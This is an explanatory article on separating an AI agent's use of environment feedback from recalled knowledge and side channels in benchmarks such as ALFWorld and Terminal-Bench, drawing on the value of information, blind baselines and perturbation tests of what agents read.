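# Separating feedback use from recalled knowledge in tests of AI agents

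## What agent tests measure, and what open-loop and closed-loop mean

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts on something outside itself. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. In an agent, some of that text specifies actions, such as terminal commands. A program called the scaffold carries out each action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next action. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a file system, a website, a game, or a set of office applications.

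Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each. The score records how often an agent finishes a task, but not how it does so. An agent can finish by using the result of each action to choose the next one, or by running a list of working commands that the model had already learned, in which case the results did not affect its actions. Researchers have built various tests to distinguish these cases.

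### One step of the loop

ALFWorld, a set of text games about household chores, is a convenient first example because its prompts are short. At each step the model receives the task, the last few observations and actions, the current observation, and a list of the actions the game currently accepts. An observation is what the environment returns. The appendix of *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) contains such a prompt, with instructions to reason in writing and then choose one action from the list. In a sample from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the game opens in a room that contains an armchair and a coffee table, and the task is to put a pillow in the armchair. If the agent goes to the coffee table, the game returns a list of what is on it, which becomes the current observation at the next step.

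*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an early design for agents that alternate reasoning and acting, expresses each step in symbols. At time t the agent has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which holds the observations o and actions a so far. It draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible action a probability. An observation is feedback to the extent that it could change that next action, so an observation that only confirms what was already certain is hardly feedback.

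The scaffold controls how much of the context the model sees, so an agent test never measures the model alone. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also says that an agent evaluation measures the scaffold and the model working together.

### From final states to a success rate

The guide also distinguishes the trajectory, which is the full record of one run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If a flight-booking agent finishes by writing that it has booked the flight, that message is part of the trajectory. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

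Most agent benchmarks grade the outcome. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of terminal tasks, the agent issues shell commands until it decides the task is complete, and then hidden test scripts run in the same container. According to *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new language model, a task counts as solved only if every test passes. The success rate is the share of runs that pass. With 89 tasks and one run each, 60 passes give 67%.

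Grading this way makes sense because most tasks have many right solutions. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, rebuilt tasks from recordings of real terminal sessions and compared the agents' commands with those in the recordings. The median overlap was only 21.4%, so requiring the human's commands would have failed many correct solutions. But this kind of grading cannot show whether the agent used what it saw. Sometimes an agent can pass without acting at all. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successes. To guard against this, Chu and colleagues require every test to fail when nothing is run, and at least one to fail when a truncated solution is run. An agent can still pass by typing a complete solution from memory without reading any output.

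### Six benchmarks that recur

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) built text versions of simulated homes with six types of chore, and held back 134 games set in rooms that do not appear in training. The agent usually has to search places such as drawers and cabinets for an object, do something to it, such as heat it, and put it in the right place.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates an online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. A run succeeds when the agent buys a product of the right type, with every requested attribute and option, within the price limit.

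*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 software problems from the public repositories of 12 popular Python packages. The model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass.

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a terminal in an isolated container and 89 tasks from fields such as software engineering, data science and scientific computing. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found defects in 28 tasks of version 2.0 and released the repaired set as version 2.1.

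*AppWorld* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) contains nine everyday apps, filled with the data of about 100 fictitious people, and 750 tasks that an agent solves by writing code. The tests check the final state of the data and look for changes that nobody asked for.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, such as which band a late member of Mother Love Bone had previously belonged to. The ReAct researchers turned it into an agent task by giving their model a tool for searching Wikipedia.

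HotpotQA and SWE-bench both began without a loop. A model received text and produced one answer or one patch.

### Open-loop and closed-loop action

The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from control engineering. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it runs for an hour every morning however warm the house is. Adding a thermostat, which switches the boiler on or off according to the temperature it measures, makes the system closed-loop.

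*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent environments, defines both terms for agents. In the open-loop case, the agent receives one initial observation o₀, chooses its whole sequence of actions at that point, and then executes it, so the policy reduces to π(aₜ | o₀). In the closed-loop case, the agent receives a new observation at every step, and the policy is π(aₜ | hₜ), where hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ) is the history of observations, actions and rewards. A reward is a numerical signal of how well the agent is doing.

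Li and colleagues classify environments as open-loop or closed-loop. They class TaskBench as open-loop because a model must specify all its tool calls from the user's request and never sees what the tools return. They class Mobile-Bench, in which agents operate phone apps, as closed-loop because the agent receives the state of the screen as it acts. But an environment that returns observations cannot make an agent use them. Policies of the form π(aₜ | hₜ) include every policy that depends on o₀ and ignores all later observations. An agent with such a policy can still keep track of where it is in a routine, because hₜ also contains its own past actions. So an agent can act open-loop in a closed-loop environment, and we cannot tell this from its success rate.

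*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines terminal agents by a loop of command execution and textual feedback. This definition describes how the parts connect, but whether the returned text changes what the agent does has to be tested.

WebShop has a clear example of open-loop action. Yao and colleagues' simplest baseline types the request into the search box word for word and buys the first result, whatever it is. It succeeded 9.6% of the time, compared with about 29% for their best trained model and 59.6% for human experts.

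Most real agents mix the two modes. In the three-dimensional version of ALFWorld, the agent chooses a destination based on what it has seen, and a path planner then executes the whole walk open-loop. Pasting ten terminal commands at once and reading the output at the end is similar. Asking which decisions depended on which observations is therefore more informative than labeling a whole agent open-loop or closed-loop.

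Whether a task is open-loop depends on whether the agent could have known a sequence of actions that solves it before it looked at the environment. If the existence of such a sequence were enough, nearly every task would be open-loop. Every Terminal-Bench task comes with a reference solution, and Chu and colleagues admit a task only if its reference script passes all the tests when it runs from start to finish. How much looking can add to the best achievable score has an exact definition.

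### Two tasks at a terminal

Suppose an agent is told to unpack the archive `data.tar.gz` into an existing folder called `output`. The command `tar -xzf data.tar.gz -C output` does this and prints nothing when it succeeds. Many tutorials contain this command, so an agent could recall it and complete the task without receiving any observations.

Suppose an agent has to fix a web server that fails to start. The log may show that another program already occupies the port, that the configuration file has a misspelt directive, that the server lacks permission to read its certificate, or that the disk is full. Each fault needs a different repair, and the agent cannot tell from the instruction which one is present. It still needs recalled knowledge, such as where logs are usually stored, what "address already in use" means and how to free a port, but it has to read the log to choose the right repair.

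Whether a task requires feedback depends on the range of starting states and on how the result is checked, as well as on the instruction. If the archive is damaged, or is really a zip file with the wrong extension, the error message matters. An agent could also try to fix the server without reading anything, by applying every common repair in turn: stop whatever holds the port, restore the default configuration, loosen the permissions, delete temporary files. If the test only requests a page from the server, this may well pass. A check for unwanted changes, like the one in AppWorld, is more likely to catch the lost configuration.

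Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) deliberately vary the starting state in *AsgardBench*, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms. One instruction, worded the same in every version, is to drink coffee from a mug and then wash the mug and put it away. In some versions the mug is dirty at the start, so the agent has to wash it before making coffee. If the sink is full, the agent has to clear it first.

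### Four sources of success

A successful run can draw on instance recall, general knowledge, side channels and feedback, often on several of them at once.

Instance recall is memory of the solution to a particular test item. It could affect SWE-bench results because the developers' fixes were public before the benchmark existed. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing problems from before and after 2023. Most models did about equally well on both; Claude 2, for example, resolved 4.87% of the older problems and 4.23% of the newer ones when given the right files. The researchers found this largely promising. With success rates below 5%, though, the comparison could hardly have detected much. It is also weak evidence about current models, because Anthropic reports that models have since gone from 40% to over 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset.

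General knowledge is knowledge of the subject rather than the specific test item, such as how `tar` works or that apples tend to be in kitchens. In the ReAct experiments, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, answered 28.7% of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory alone, without using the environment, and 27.4% when it reasoned and searched Wikipedia. This isn't evidence against looking things up, because the search tool was weak, returning only the first five sentences of a page, and searching did better on a fact-checking set called Fever, by 60.9% to 57.1%. We can't tell from the score how much of the 28.7% was instance recall, since HotpotQA had been public for four years.

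Agents can legitimately use general knowledge, and Shridhar and colleagues designed ALFWorld partly to test whether agents can apply it in unfamiliar rooms. The scaffold can also give the agent a ready-made routine. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the success of ReAct agents in ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the test task.

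A side channel is an input other than the observation that reveals the state of the environment. The standard example is the list of permitted actions in ALFWorld. According to *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), the list contains exactly those actions whose preconditions hold. If it includes taking a bowl from a cabinet, the agent can infer that the bowl is there without reading the description of the cabinet. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, an audit of ALFWorld, call the list a complete side channel. An agent that relies on the list is still responding to the environment in a sense, because the list changes with the state, but few real workplaces offer such a list.

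An agent uses feedback when its next action depends on what the observation contained, so that a different observation would have led to a suitably different action. This use can be minimal. When an action fails in ALFWorld, the game returns only "Nothing happens", and Shridhar and colleagues found that a deterministic agent tends to repeat the same mistake. They therefore had the agent generate alternative wordings after each failure. This uses feedback, but a rule the researchers wrote triggers the new wordings, and the model does not have to learn anything from the message.

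### Scores as forecasts

People mostly use an agent's test score to predict how well it will do on other tasks. A company that picks an agent because it did well on Terminal-Bench wants it to work on the company's own servers, which are not in Terminal-Bench. This is why the source of the agent's success matters. If the agent were only ever given the tasks in the test, it would hardly matter whether it relied on recall, just as it hardly matters that system administrators type `tar` options from memory.

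Remembering a test item does not help an agent on new servers. General knowledge should carry over as long as the servers resemble what the model has read about, but it can mislead the agent if someone has renamed a tool or put the logs in an unusual place. A list of permitted actions helps only if the new interface provides one. An agent that acts on what it sees has a chance of noticing that its expectations were wrong.

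Agent rankings seem to change far less when a benchmark is repaired than when a different benchmark is used. Chu and colleagues found that Terminal-Bench scores barely predicted results on 200 tasks rebuilt from real terminal sessions, with a correlation of 0.20. The best system solved 62.5% of those tasks. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench itself, the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions.

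The weak correlation could have causes other than recalled solutions. The rebuilt tasks involve different work, and 91% of the commands they cover do not occur in Terminal-Bench. The number of systems was also modest. Speed affects these scores too. Buchanan and colleagues closed a 20-percentage-point gap between scaffolds running GPT-5.4 just by extending the time limit. Measuring how much of a score depends on feedback requires experiments that change what the agent sees and hold the rest of the test constant.

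## When a task needs feedback at all

The definition compares two best possible scores. V_closed is the highest success rate that any policy can reach on a task when it may react to every observation. V_open is the highest success rate of any policy that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. The value of feedback is the difference:

value of feedback = V_closed − V_open

Planning researchers call this quantity the value of information. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea to work by Howard in 1966. The value cannot be negative, because a policy that can react to observations can also ignore them.

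Both success rates are averages over the task's possible start states. The probabilities of those states represent what the agent knows before it acts, so the value of feedback depends on the agent's prior knowledge as well as on the environment.

### A key in one of four boxes

Suppose a key is in one of four boxes, all equally likely, and the agent may submit one box. Without looking, it succeeds a quarter of the time whichever box it picks, so V_open is 1/4. If it may open one box first, its best success rate is 1/2, because it finds the key a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among the other three boxes. Two looks give 3/4. Three looks give 1, because if all three boxes are empty, the key must be in the fourth. The value of feedback is then 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

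Now suppose the key is in the first box with probability 0.7 and in each of the others with probability 0.1, and the agent has learned these odds in training. It can submit the first box without looking and succeed 70% of the time. Three looks now add only 0.3 to its probability of success, and a single look adds 0.1 instead of 0.25. Learned odds also help agents in ALFWorld, where household objects have usual places. But if the test is equally likely to put the key in any box, an agent that always submits the first box succeeds only 1/4 of the time.

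An agent with instance recall gains nothing from feedback. Feedback is also unnecessary for success if wrong submissions carry no penalty and the agent has enough attempts. With four submissions, it can try all four boxes, ignore the replies and always succeed, much like the agent that applies every common repair to a broken web server. Stopping when the feedback confirms the right box would reduce the number of submissions from four to an average of 2.5, but a plain success rate does not record this.

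### Known starts and predictable results

If the agent knows the start state and every action has a predictable result, feedback has no value. Under the best closed-loop policy, the start state and the first action determine the first observation, which determines the second action, and so on to the end. The full list of actions can therefore be worked out in advance, and following it without feedback does exactly as well. Lecture slides on dynamic programming from MIT (2015) give this result for deterministic problems.

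Both conditions matter. The four boxes are perfectly predictable, since opening one always reveals what is in it, but feedback has value because the agent does not know where the key starts. In a chess example from the same slides, the start is known but the results are not. Suppose a player has a two-game match in which bold play wins 45% of games and loses the rest, timid play draws 90% and loses the rest, and one more bold game settles a tied match. The closed-loop policy, which is to play timidly only when ahead, wins about 54% of matches, compared with about 43% for the best fixed plan.

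Agent environments differ in the same way. Li and colleagues classify movement on a fixed map as deterministic. In the grid game Frozen Lake, a step on slippery ice can take the agent to a neighboring square it did not choose. Live websites also change without warning.

A terminal task in a container usually starts from the same files every time, and most shell commands are predictable. Feedback is therefore useful mostly for showing the agent what is inside the container.

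### Plans that work from every start

Conformant planning is the search for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible start state. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) credits the term to Goldman and Boddy in 1996, and adds that the plan must also work for every possible outcome of its actions. In the standard example, a bomb is in one of several packages. Dunking a package in the toilet defuses any bomb in it but clogs the toilet until it is flushed. Dunking every package and flushing after each one works wherever the bomb is.

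To find such a plan, a planner can track the set of states that are still possible, called a belief state. Each action turns this set into a new one. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) therefore describes conformant planning as a search for a path from the initial belief state to one in which every state meets the goal.

Contingent planning allows the plan to branch on observations. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) defines it as the conformant model plus a sensor model, which specifies what the agent observes in each state after each action. *Answer Set Planning* (2022), a survey, gives an example that requires a branch. A security robot must make sure that a window is locked. It knows that the window is closed, but not whether it is locked. Flipping the lock would unlock a window that is already locked, so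 the robot has to check first and flip the lock only if the window is unlocked.

The absence of a conformant plan here depends on a rule about impossible actions. A conformant plan may not include an action that one of the possible states forbids, so the robot may not try to push up a window that could be locked. But suppose that impossible actions simply do nothing. Then the robot can push the window up, flip the lock, push the window down and flip the lock again:

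- If the window starts closed, it opens, the first flip does nothing, it closes, and the second flip locks it.
- If it starts locked, the first push does nothing, the first flip unlocks it, the second push does nothing, and the second flip locks it again.

A robot can make sure a window is locked without checking it first, because trying to lock a locked window changes nothing. Many commands in terminals and text games are similar: when they don't apply, they return an error message and leave everything as it was. Some tasks that seem to require a check may therefore be solvable without one.

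A conformant plan must succeed every time without feedback, so the lack of one doesn't show that feedback would help much, or at all. If the best fixed plan works 99% of the time, no conformant plan exists, but feedback can add at most one percentage point. If nobody can open the boxes before submitting, the best success rate is 1/4 with or without feedback.

### What a bit of information can buy

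Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of state x. Four equally likely boxes have an entropy of 2 bits. If the agent has learned that the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.36 bits, so prior knowledge has removed about 0.64 bits of uncertainty before the agent looks at anything.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on what a controller can do with the information it gathers:

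ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Here X is the state before the action and C is the controller's choice of action. ΔH_closed is how much a closed-loop controller lowers the system's entropy, and ΔH_open is the most that open-loop control, which acts without observing the state, can lower it. The mutual information I(X;C) is the number of bits the choice carries about the state. Each bit gathered can therefore lower the entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could.

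*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, states the assumptions more clearly. The controller observes once and acts once, choosing from a fixed set of actions. ΔH_open is the largest entropy reduction that any of these actions can achieve from any starting distribution. It has to cover every starting distribution because an observation changes the distribution that the action starts from.

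The proof is short. After each possible observation, the controller is in effect an open-loop controller acting on the updated probabilities, so its action removes at most ΔH_open of entropy. The average entropy that remains given C is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open, and the entropy that remains without knowledge of C is at least as high. The bound follows because H(X) − H(X|C) equals I(X;C).

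The four boxes can be placed in a circle, with the final state defined as the number of places from the submitted box to the key. Submitting a given box only relabels the four possibilities, so ΔH_open is zero. If success is certain, the final state is always zero and has no entropy. To be sure of success, an agent must therefore gather 2 bits when the odds are equal, and about 1.36 bits when it has learned the uneven odds.

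The bound concerns entropy, which differs from success. An agent that always submits the box next to the key never succeeds, even though it leaves no uncertainty about the final state. The bound also covers only one action, and agents usually take many. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions analogous results for repeated actions in physical systems, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions. Neither the bound nor these other results give a direct way to convert bits into benchmark scores.

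Some information has no effect on the best decision. Suppose the agent cannot open any boxes but finds a note that names the right box 60% of the time and otherwise names one of the other three at random. If each box is equally likely to hold the key, following the note raises success from 25% to 60%. But with the learned odds, the agent should submit the first box whichever box the note names. Even if the note names the second box, the key is still more likely to be in the first, by 52% to 33%. Laouar and colleagues use this kind of case to speed up planning. Their planner ignores observations when reacting to them would add little and considers them again when they matter.

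### How far a fixed plan can fall behind

Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, compared fixed and adaptive plans by dividing one score by the other. In their problem, someone packs a knapsack with items that have known values and random sizes. The sizes are independent and have known distributions, but the packer learns each item's size only by putting it in. Items can't be removed, and the process ends when the knapsack overflows, with no credit for the item that overflowed it.

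A nonadaptive policy follows a fixed order of items, while an adaptive policy chooses each item based on the space left. The adaptivity gap is the largest ratio, over all instances of the problem, of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best nonadaptive policy's. Dean and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 4 for this problem.

One of their examples has a knapsack of capacity 1 and three items worth 1 each. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, item 2 has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9. Where an item has two possible sizes, each is equally likely. The best fixed order has an expected value of 1.5. The adaptive policy packs item 1 first, then item 2 if item 1 was small or item 3 if it was large. Its expected value is 1.75, which is 7/6 of the best fixed order's. In another example the ratio is close to 5/4, so the true gap for the knapsack is between 5/4 and 4.

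The factor of 4 does not apply to agent tasks in general. The four boxes happen to have a ratio of 4 with equal odds and three looks, but with 100 boxes and 99 looks the ratio is 100. According to a talk abstract published by Microsoft, on joint work with Dean and Goemans, the gap in a related packing problem can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. Dean and colleagues also point out that a fixed plan makes no sense for some problems, because no solution is valid unless it reacts to what happens. Copying a freshly generated password from a file is such a problem for an agent.

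### Needing feedback and using it

An agent can ignore feedback that a task requires. It can even respond to every observation and still gain almost nothing, even when using the feedback well would help a lot.

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simple control problem in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*. A controller tries to keep a randomly disturbed quantity near zero with little control effort, and stronger actions give it clearer observations. Certainty-equivalent control, a common strategy, treats the current estimate as exact. When that estimate is close to zero, the controller acts weakly, so its observations are unclear and its estimate stays poor.

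In some settings, the best policy's advantage over open-loop control grows in proportion to the length of the run, while certainty-equivalent control's advantage never exceeds a fixed amount. Occasionally taking an action just for the information is enough to make the advantage grow with the length of the run. A terminal agent that reads all its output but never lists the files in a directory may have a problem similar to that of certainty-equivalent control.

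The four boxes show how the need for feedback and its use combine. In both rows below, the odds are equal and the agent may look in three boxes before it submits anything.

| Task | Agent uses feedback | Agent follows a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| One submission: feedback is worth 3/4 | Looks for the key and submits that box; succeeds every time | Submits the first box; succeeds 1/4 of the time |
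| Four free submissions: feedback is worth 0 | Looks for the key and submits that box; succeeds every time | Submits all four boxes; succeeds every time |

The success rate distinguishes the two agents only when there is a single submission. Even then, a low score is ambiguous, because an agent that looks in the boxes but misreads what it sees may do no better than one that guesses. A score reliably above V_open is stronger evidence, because the agent must have used observations or a side channel, or known more in advance than the calculation of V_open assumed.

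For most real benchmarks, V_open is too hard to calculate because it is a maximum over every possible sequence of actions. But the score of any program that ignores its observations is a lower limit on V_open. If such a program passes 60% of a benchmark, feedback can add at most 40 percentage points to the best achievable score.

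## Scripts that solve a benchmark while barely looking

Blind baselines are an old way to check whether a test requires looking. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture, a blind baseline gets only the question. *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) describes an early one that answered 17.15% of the questions correctly. The best model that was also given the pictures answered only 19.43% correctly. People guessing without the pictures got 7.86%, so the blind model had probably learned which answers were common in the dataset.

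*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed how such a bias arises. In the VQA dataset, people wrote questions while looking at a picture, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only if there was one. For questions that began "Do you see a", answering "yes" was right 87% of the time. A model that didn't see the pictures scored 48% on the whole dataset, and three models that did scored 54% to 60%. The researchers then looked for a second, similar picture for each question that would change the correct answer. A program that ignores the pictures gives the same answer for both, so it must get at least one wrong. On the new data, the best existing model's score fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. AsgardBench applies the same idea to agents by varying the start state for a single instruction.

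### Agents that move without seeing

The same problem turned up in a task where an agent walks through a simulated house to answer a question such as what color the car is. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested a program that never enters the house. The program finds the most similar question in the training set and returns the most common answer to it. It was right 48.5% of the time. The best walking agent scored 53.6% when it started 10 steps from the object and 44.3% when it started 50 steps away. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set.

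In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) tested agents that follow written directions through photographed homes. In unfamiliar homes, an agent that received the directions but no images reached its destination 22.1% of the time, compared with 19.6% for one that received both. An agent with neither directions nor images succeeded 17.1% of the time, slightly more often than the published baseline, which picks a random direction and walks up to five steps. The agent still knew which moves were possible at each step, so it could tell when it faced a wall.

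These results depended on how the agents were trained. In the first experiment, the agents always followed the correct route during training. When they trained by following their own choices instead, the full agent reached 21.8%, the agent without images 13.9%, and the agent with neither input 3.2%.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across six benchmarks with the images removed. That figure includes some lucky guesses, because the calculation does not subtract the score expected by chance.

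*Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested a small vision-language model in simulated houses. The model never reached its target in 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, almost the same as the 45.4% it scored without any images. When the researchers replayed the correct route and supplied the relevant frames, the score rose to 57.4%. Some of this gain may come from another side channel, the number of frames. For questions about how many rooms the robot had entered, that number often equaled the answer, and simply counting frames answers 59.5% of them correctly.

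### Replaying an Atari game

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. In its original version, every game began in the same state, and the same actions always had the same results. An agent could therefore replay a good sequence of actions without needing feedback.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes one such script, called the Brute. It records every sequence of actions it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally inserts a random action to look for something better. According to an earlier study cited in the paper, the Brute beat the best learning method of its time on 45 of 55 games. In the paper's own test, it won on two of five games, and on Freeway it scored 1.1 points against about 32 for the learning agents.

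Their remedy was sticky actions. At each time step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A sequence with 20 changes of action then runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delays. The table shows average scores in the two games that the Brute had won. DQN is a well-known agent that learns to play from the screen image.

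| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky | DQN, original | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Other researchers had tried to stop replay by making the agent wait for a random number of steps at the start. Machado and colleagues found this inadequate, because the game is perfectly predictable after the wait and programs like the Brute still do well. Sticky actions keep the results uncertain throughout the game.

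A similar worry applies to robots today. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concluded that scores above 90% on a set of simulated robot tasks largely reflect memorized routines. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, made objects heavier in such tasks and signaled the change in the instruction or the image, for example by showing a mug full of coffee. Most models lifted the heavier objects much as before, and their success rates fell.

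### Text games without meaning

In a text adventure such as Zork I, the player reads a description and types a command. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, found that the agents of the time could play without understanding the text. The researchers replaced every observation and command with a hash, a number computed from the text. Two sentences that differ by one word get unrelated hashes, so the agent cannot learn anything from their similarity.

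Across 12 games, agents trained on hashes of the text ended with an average of 25% of the available points, while agents trained on the real text ended with 21%. In Pentari, hashing nearly doubled the score.

The agents apparently still used their observations as labels for situations. The same text always gives the same hash, so an agent could recognize a situation and repeat what had worked there. When the researchers cut each observation down to the name of the location, the average score fell to 12%. Such labels work as long as an agent keeps playing the same game, but training on hashed Zork I gave an agent no advantage in its sequel, Zork III.

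The agents also chose their commands from a list of commands that would work at that point in the game. *TEXTWORLDEXPRESS* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) reports that nearly all text-game agents needed such a list, which simulators usually made by trying every combination of action and object. The hashing study notes that such a list reveals part of the game's state.

### A routine that solves ALFWorld

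ALFWorld supplies a list of this kind too. In November 2026, Chen and Chen released LOOKOUT, a set of tests for what ALFWorld agents actually read. It includes a script called Patrol, which does the following:

1. Before the test, it counts how often each type of object lies in each type of place, such as a cabinet or a table, in the training games.
2. In a new room, it ranks the places by how often they held the type of object it needs.
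3. It goes to the next place in the ranking and opens it if it is closed.
4. It checks one fact, which is whether the object is there. If not, it returns to step 3.
5. Once it has found the object, it runs a fixed ending for that type of chore.

In one test game, the task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Patrol looks in cabinets 6, 5 and 4, finds a bowl in cabinet 4, takes it, washes it and puts it away. This takes ten steps.

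Patrol solved all 134 games set in unseen rooms, in 9.7 steps on average. A hand-written expert program that comes with ALFWorld solved 90.3% of them, even though it can read the game's internal state. Patrol also solved 138 of the 140 games set in rooms from the training set. In one of its two failures, Patrol ran out of steps before reaching a ladle on a dining table, which it had ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, the game rejected its command to go to a desk, so it never looked there.

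Chen and Chen then wrote a version of Patrol that ignores the observations and reads only the list of permitted actions. This version also solved every unseen game.

To separate the two sources of information, the researchers added decoys to the list so that it included an action for taking the target object at every location. The success rate of the version that reads the list fell to 18.7%, while the version that reads the observations still solved every task.

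Another test made actions such as taking or washing an object fail 30% of the time. Failed actions changed nothing and returned the message "Nothing happens". Patrol ignores such messages, and its success rate fell to 33.6%. This is about as expected, since three actions in a row all work with probability 0.7³, or 34%. With one extra rule, to repeat any action that returns this message, Patrol again solved every unseen game and needed fewer than two extra steps on average.

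### Measuring what an agent reads

A script's author knows what it reads, but for a language model this takes an experiment. Chen and Chen took 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved and edited what the agent would see, so that the correct next action changed. They made four kinds of edit:

- adding the object where there was none
- removing it from where it was
- replacing the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens"
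- showing a closed container as open and empty

They applied each edit to the observation, to the list of permitted actions, or to both. The responsiveness to an edit e is

Rₑ = σₑ [π(Aₑ | xᵉ) − π(Aₑ | x)]

Here x is the original input, xᵉ is the edited one, and Aₑ is the action that the edit should make more or less likely. π is the probability that the agent chooses this action, and σₑ is +1 if the edit should raise that probability and −1 if it should lower it. An agent that follows the edit perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0.

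Suppose an agent arrives at a cabinet that contains a bowl, which it needs. The researchers sample its next action eight times, and it takes the bowl every time, so π(Aₑ | x) = 1. They then remove the bowl from the input and sample again. If the agent still tries to take it in two of the eight samples, π(Aₑ | xᵉ) = 0.25. The edit should lower this probability, so σₑ = −1 and

Rₑ = −(0.25 − 1) = 0.75

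Comparing an agent's responsiveness to each of the two inputs shows which one it relies on. If its responsiveness is the same when only the list changes as when both inputs change, and close to zero when only the observation changes, the agent is relying on the list.

One weakness is that editing only one input makes the observation and the action list contradict each other. If the observation mentions a bowl but the list has no action for taking it, an agent that moves on may have read both and reasonably trusted the list. The values for edits to both inputs don't have this problem.

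### What the trained agents did

Chen and Chen tested 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Other researchers had trained these models on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and receives rewards for success. GiGPO, GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the percentage of unseen games that each agent solved.

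| Test | GiGPO, 7B | GiGPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | PPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 91.8 | 79.1 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| Observations emptied | 74.6 | 52.2 | 18.7 | 25.4 |
| Decoys in the list | 83.6 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| Emptied and decoys | 23.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Actions fail 30% of the time | 87.3 | 67.2 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| True hint | 99.3 | 91.8 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| False hint | 64.9 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 34.3 |

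The best agent, GiGPO-7B, still solved 74.6% of the games when every observation was empty. This doesn't show that it hardly needs feedback, because the list still changed with the state of the game. With empty observations and decoys in the list, it solved only 23.9%. Evidently it could get most of what it needed from either the observations or the list. Even in that test, the agent got some feedback, because the decoys only hide where the object is. The rest of the list still shows, for example, whether the agent is holding something it could wash.

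The agents also differed in which input they relied on more. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, GiGPO-7B had a responsiveness of 0.50 to changes in the observation and 0.25 to changes in the list. The 1.5B model trained with the same method had 0.24 and 0.44. Success rates alone would not show that the smaller model relied more on the list.

GiGPO-7B hardly reacted when the game reported that an action had failed. Its responsiveness to this edit was 0.03, even though the researchers changed both inputs. In the full games with failing actions, it repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, yet its success rate fell by just 4.5 percentage points, or six games. It did use feedback to recover, but slowly and mostly through the side channel. It usually detected the problem later, when the list did not include the next action it needed, and it took 7.4 extra steps per game as a result.

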